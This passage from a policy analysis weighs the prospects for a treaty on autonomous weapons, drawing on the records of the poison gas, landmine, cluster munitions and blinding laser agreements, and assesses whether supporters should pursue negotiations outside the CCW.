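Several arms agreements have had no inspectors, including the 1925 ban on the use of poison gas and the CCW. CNAS argues that states hold back in wartime mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany did not use gas in the Second World War against enemies that could retaliate with it, though it murdered people with gas in its camps. Several major powers had said they would stop observing the ban if an enemy broke it first.

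CNAS goes further and concludes that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether states obey it. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. This supports the American case for voluntary guidelines more than the campaigners' case for a protocol. But much of the evidence comes from world wars and the Cold War, when survival was at stake, so it is less useful for predicting peacetime decisions about what to buy and test. In many countries a ratified treaty also changes domestic law, which gives courts, parliaments and military lawyers rules to enforce.

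Fear of retaliation deters breaches only if the victim can recognise them. Doctors can usually identify a gas attack from the injuries. An army hit by a drone may never find out whether a pilot chose the target, so it would not know whether the attack breached the accord. It might retaliate over a breach that never happened, or overlook a real one. This is the best reason to build an accord around visible conduct, even though such rules have failed before.

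### Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The other objection is that an accord would achieve little if the main military powers stayed out. Governments have already tried accords without them on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. By contrast, all four powers joined the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, China in 1998, India and Russia in 1999, and the United States in 2009.

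| Agreement | Approximate membership | Which of the four joined | Recent conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | 110 | All four | No confirmed use in war of a laser built to blind |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 160, after five withdrawals | None | Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 110, after one withdrawal | None | Russia and Ukraine have used them, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine |

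Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced some states that stayed out. The number of countries making anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them almost disappeared. The United States stopped producing them in 1997. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016, after demand fell and the weapons became a political liability.

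This restraint weakened when a large war began. Russia used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines after invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from July 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in November 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty.

Members then began to leave. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. The mine treaty does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

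CNAS counted the bans on mines and cluster munitions as largely successful, but it published its study in October 2022, before the American transfers and the withdrawals. Those events suggest that such a treaty can restrain non-members while they have little need for the weapon, but can lose members that feel threatened by a state that still uses it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain than the mine ban, because armies expect to rely on those weapons more than they did on mines.

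The laser protocol has lasted better, but great-power membership is probably not the only reason. The ban was narrow, and few armies had fielded the weapons. CNAS notes that forces can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little. When a weapon has so little military value, great powers are more willing to join a ban and less tempted to cheat. China's proposed ban on weapons that nobody can stop would fit this pattern, but a ban on munitions that choose their own targets would not.

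A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to monitor than the mine treaty, even among willing members. A government can report how many mines it has destroyed and invite others to watch, but it has nothing comparable to show when it removes the autonomous mode from its drones.

### Should supporters leave the CCW?

The November mandate, which promises neither negotiations nor a binding text, has revived the idea of a treaty outside the CCW. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called on the day the talks ended for supporters to take the issue elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already recommended this because major military powers repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals with majority support. Its three models were the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which a group of willing governments negotiated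 independently, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the General Assembly.

The main attraction of an independent process is that no single state could stop it, as Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2022) argues. The two earlier independent processes were also quick. Canada invited governments to negotiate a mine ban in October 1996, and they signed it 14 months later. Talks on cluster munitions opened in Oslo in February 2007 and produced a text by May 2008. The Future of Life Institute adds that governments began the cluster munitions talks without an agreed definition of the weapon and settled on one near the end, which suggests that the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon need not delay a treaty.

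The CCW's record is a reason to take the talks elsewhere. According to Antena 3, citing the Guardian, it has adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That is only slightly overstated, since a 2003 protocol the parties adopted on clearing unexploded munitions after a war bans no weapon. Many countries also have no say in the CCW because they have not joined it. Antena 3 reports that on the last day of the November conference, Egypt's delegates shouted at the president after several non-members were excluded from the talks. A General Assembly process would be open to all these non-members.

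Enough states might join to make a treaty worthwhile. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, and 98 is not far below the number of states in the cluster munitions convention. But some of the 98 may want a binding instrument only if the main producers accept it too.

Such a treaty might do more to slow the spread of autonomous weapons than to restrain the four powers. WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee, quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute as saying that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some of these weapons. Members could ban exports and make private possession a crime without waiting for the United States or Russia. But their rules would not stop a Chinese or Russian company from selling to the same buyers, and the easier a weapon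 is to make, the more countries have to cooperate to control it.

The case for staying in the CCW is that only this forum includes all four powers. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the nuclear ban without them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The new CCW mandate also allows for a binding protocol, and Izumi Nakamitsu urged governments to use the mandate to produce "the strongest possible" instrument, according to Anews. The ICRC was less attached to the forum and said states must "find a way" to deliver on the call for negotiations that 163 of them had backed in October.

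Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* warns against treating anything short of a ban as a failure, because governments may agree on more than they realise. The September text partly supports this, since the four powers accepted a common description of the weapons and a requirement for human control and judgment. Governments that left now would risk losing that agreement, though they could copy the wording into their own treaty.

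Supporters could also do both, attending the expert group until 2028 while preparing a separate treaty. The threat of a separate treaty might make Russia and the United States more flexible. But the two efforts can interfere with each other, as they did over cluster munitions. After the 2008 ban, the CCW parties kept working on a weaker protocol for the states that hadn't joined the ban, which held most of the world's stockpiles. The United States led the push for the protocol, and China, India and Russia were prepared to accept it. About 50 governments, many of them members of the 2008 convention, rejected it in 2011 because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had already banned. That left the four powers with no specific limits on cluster munitions.
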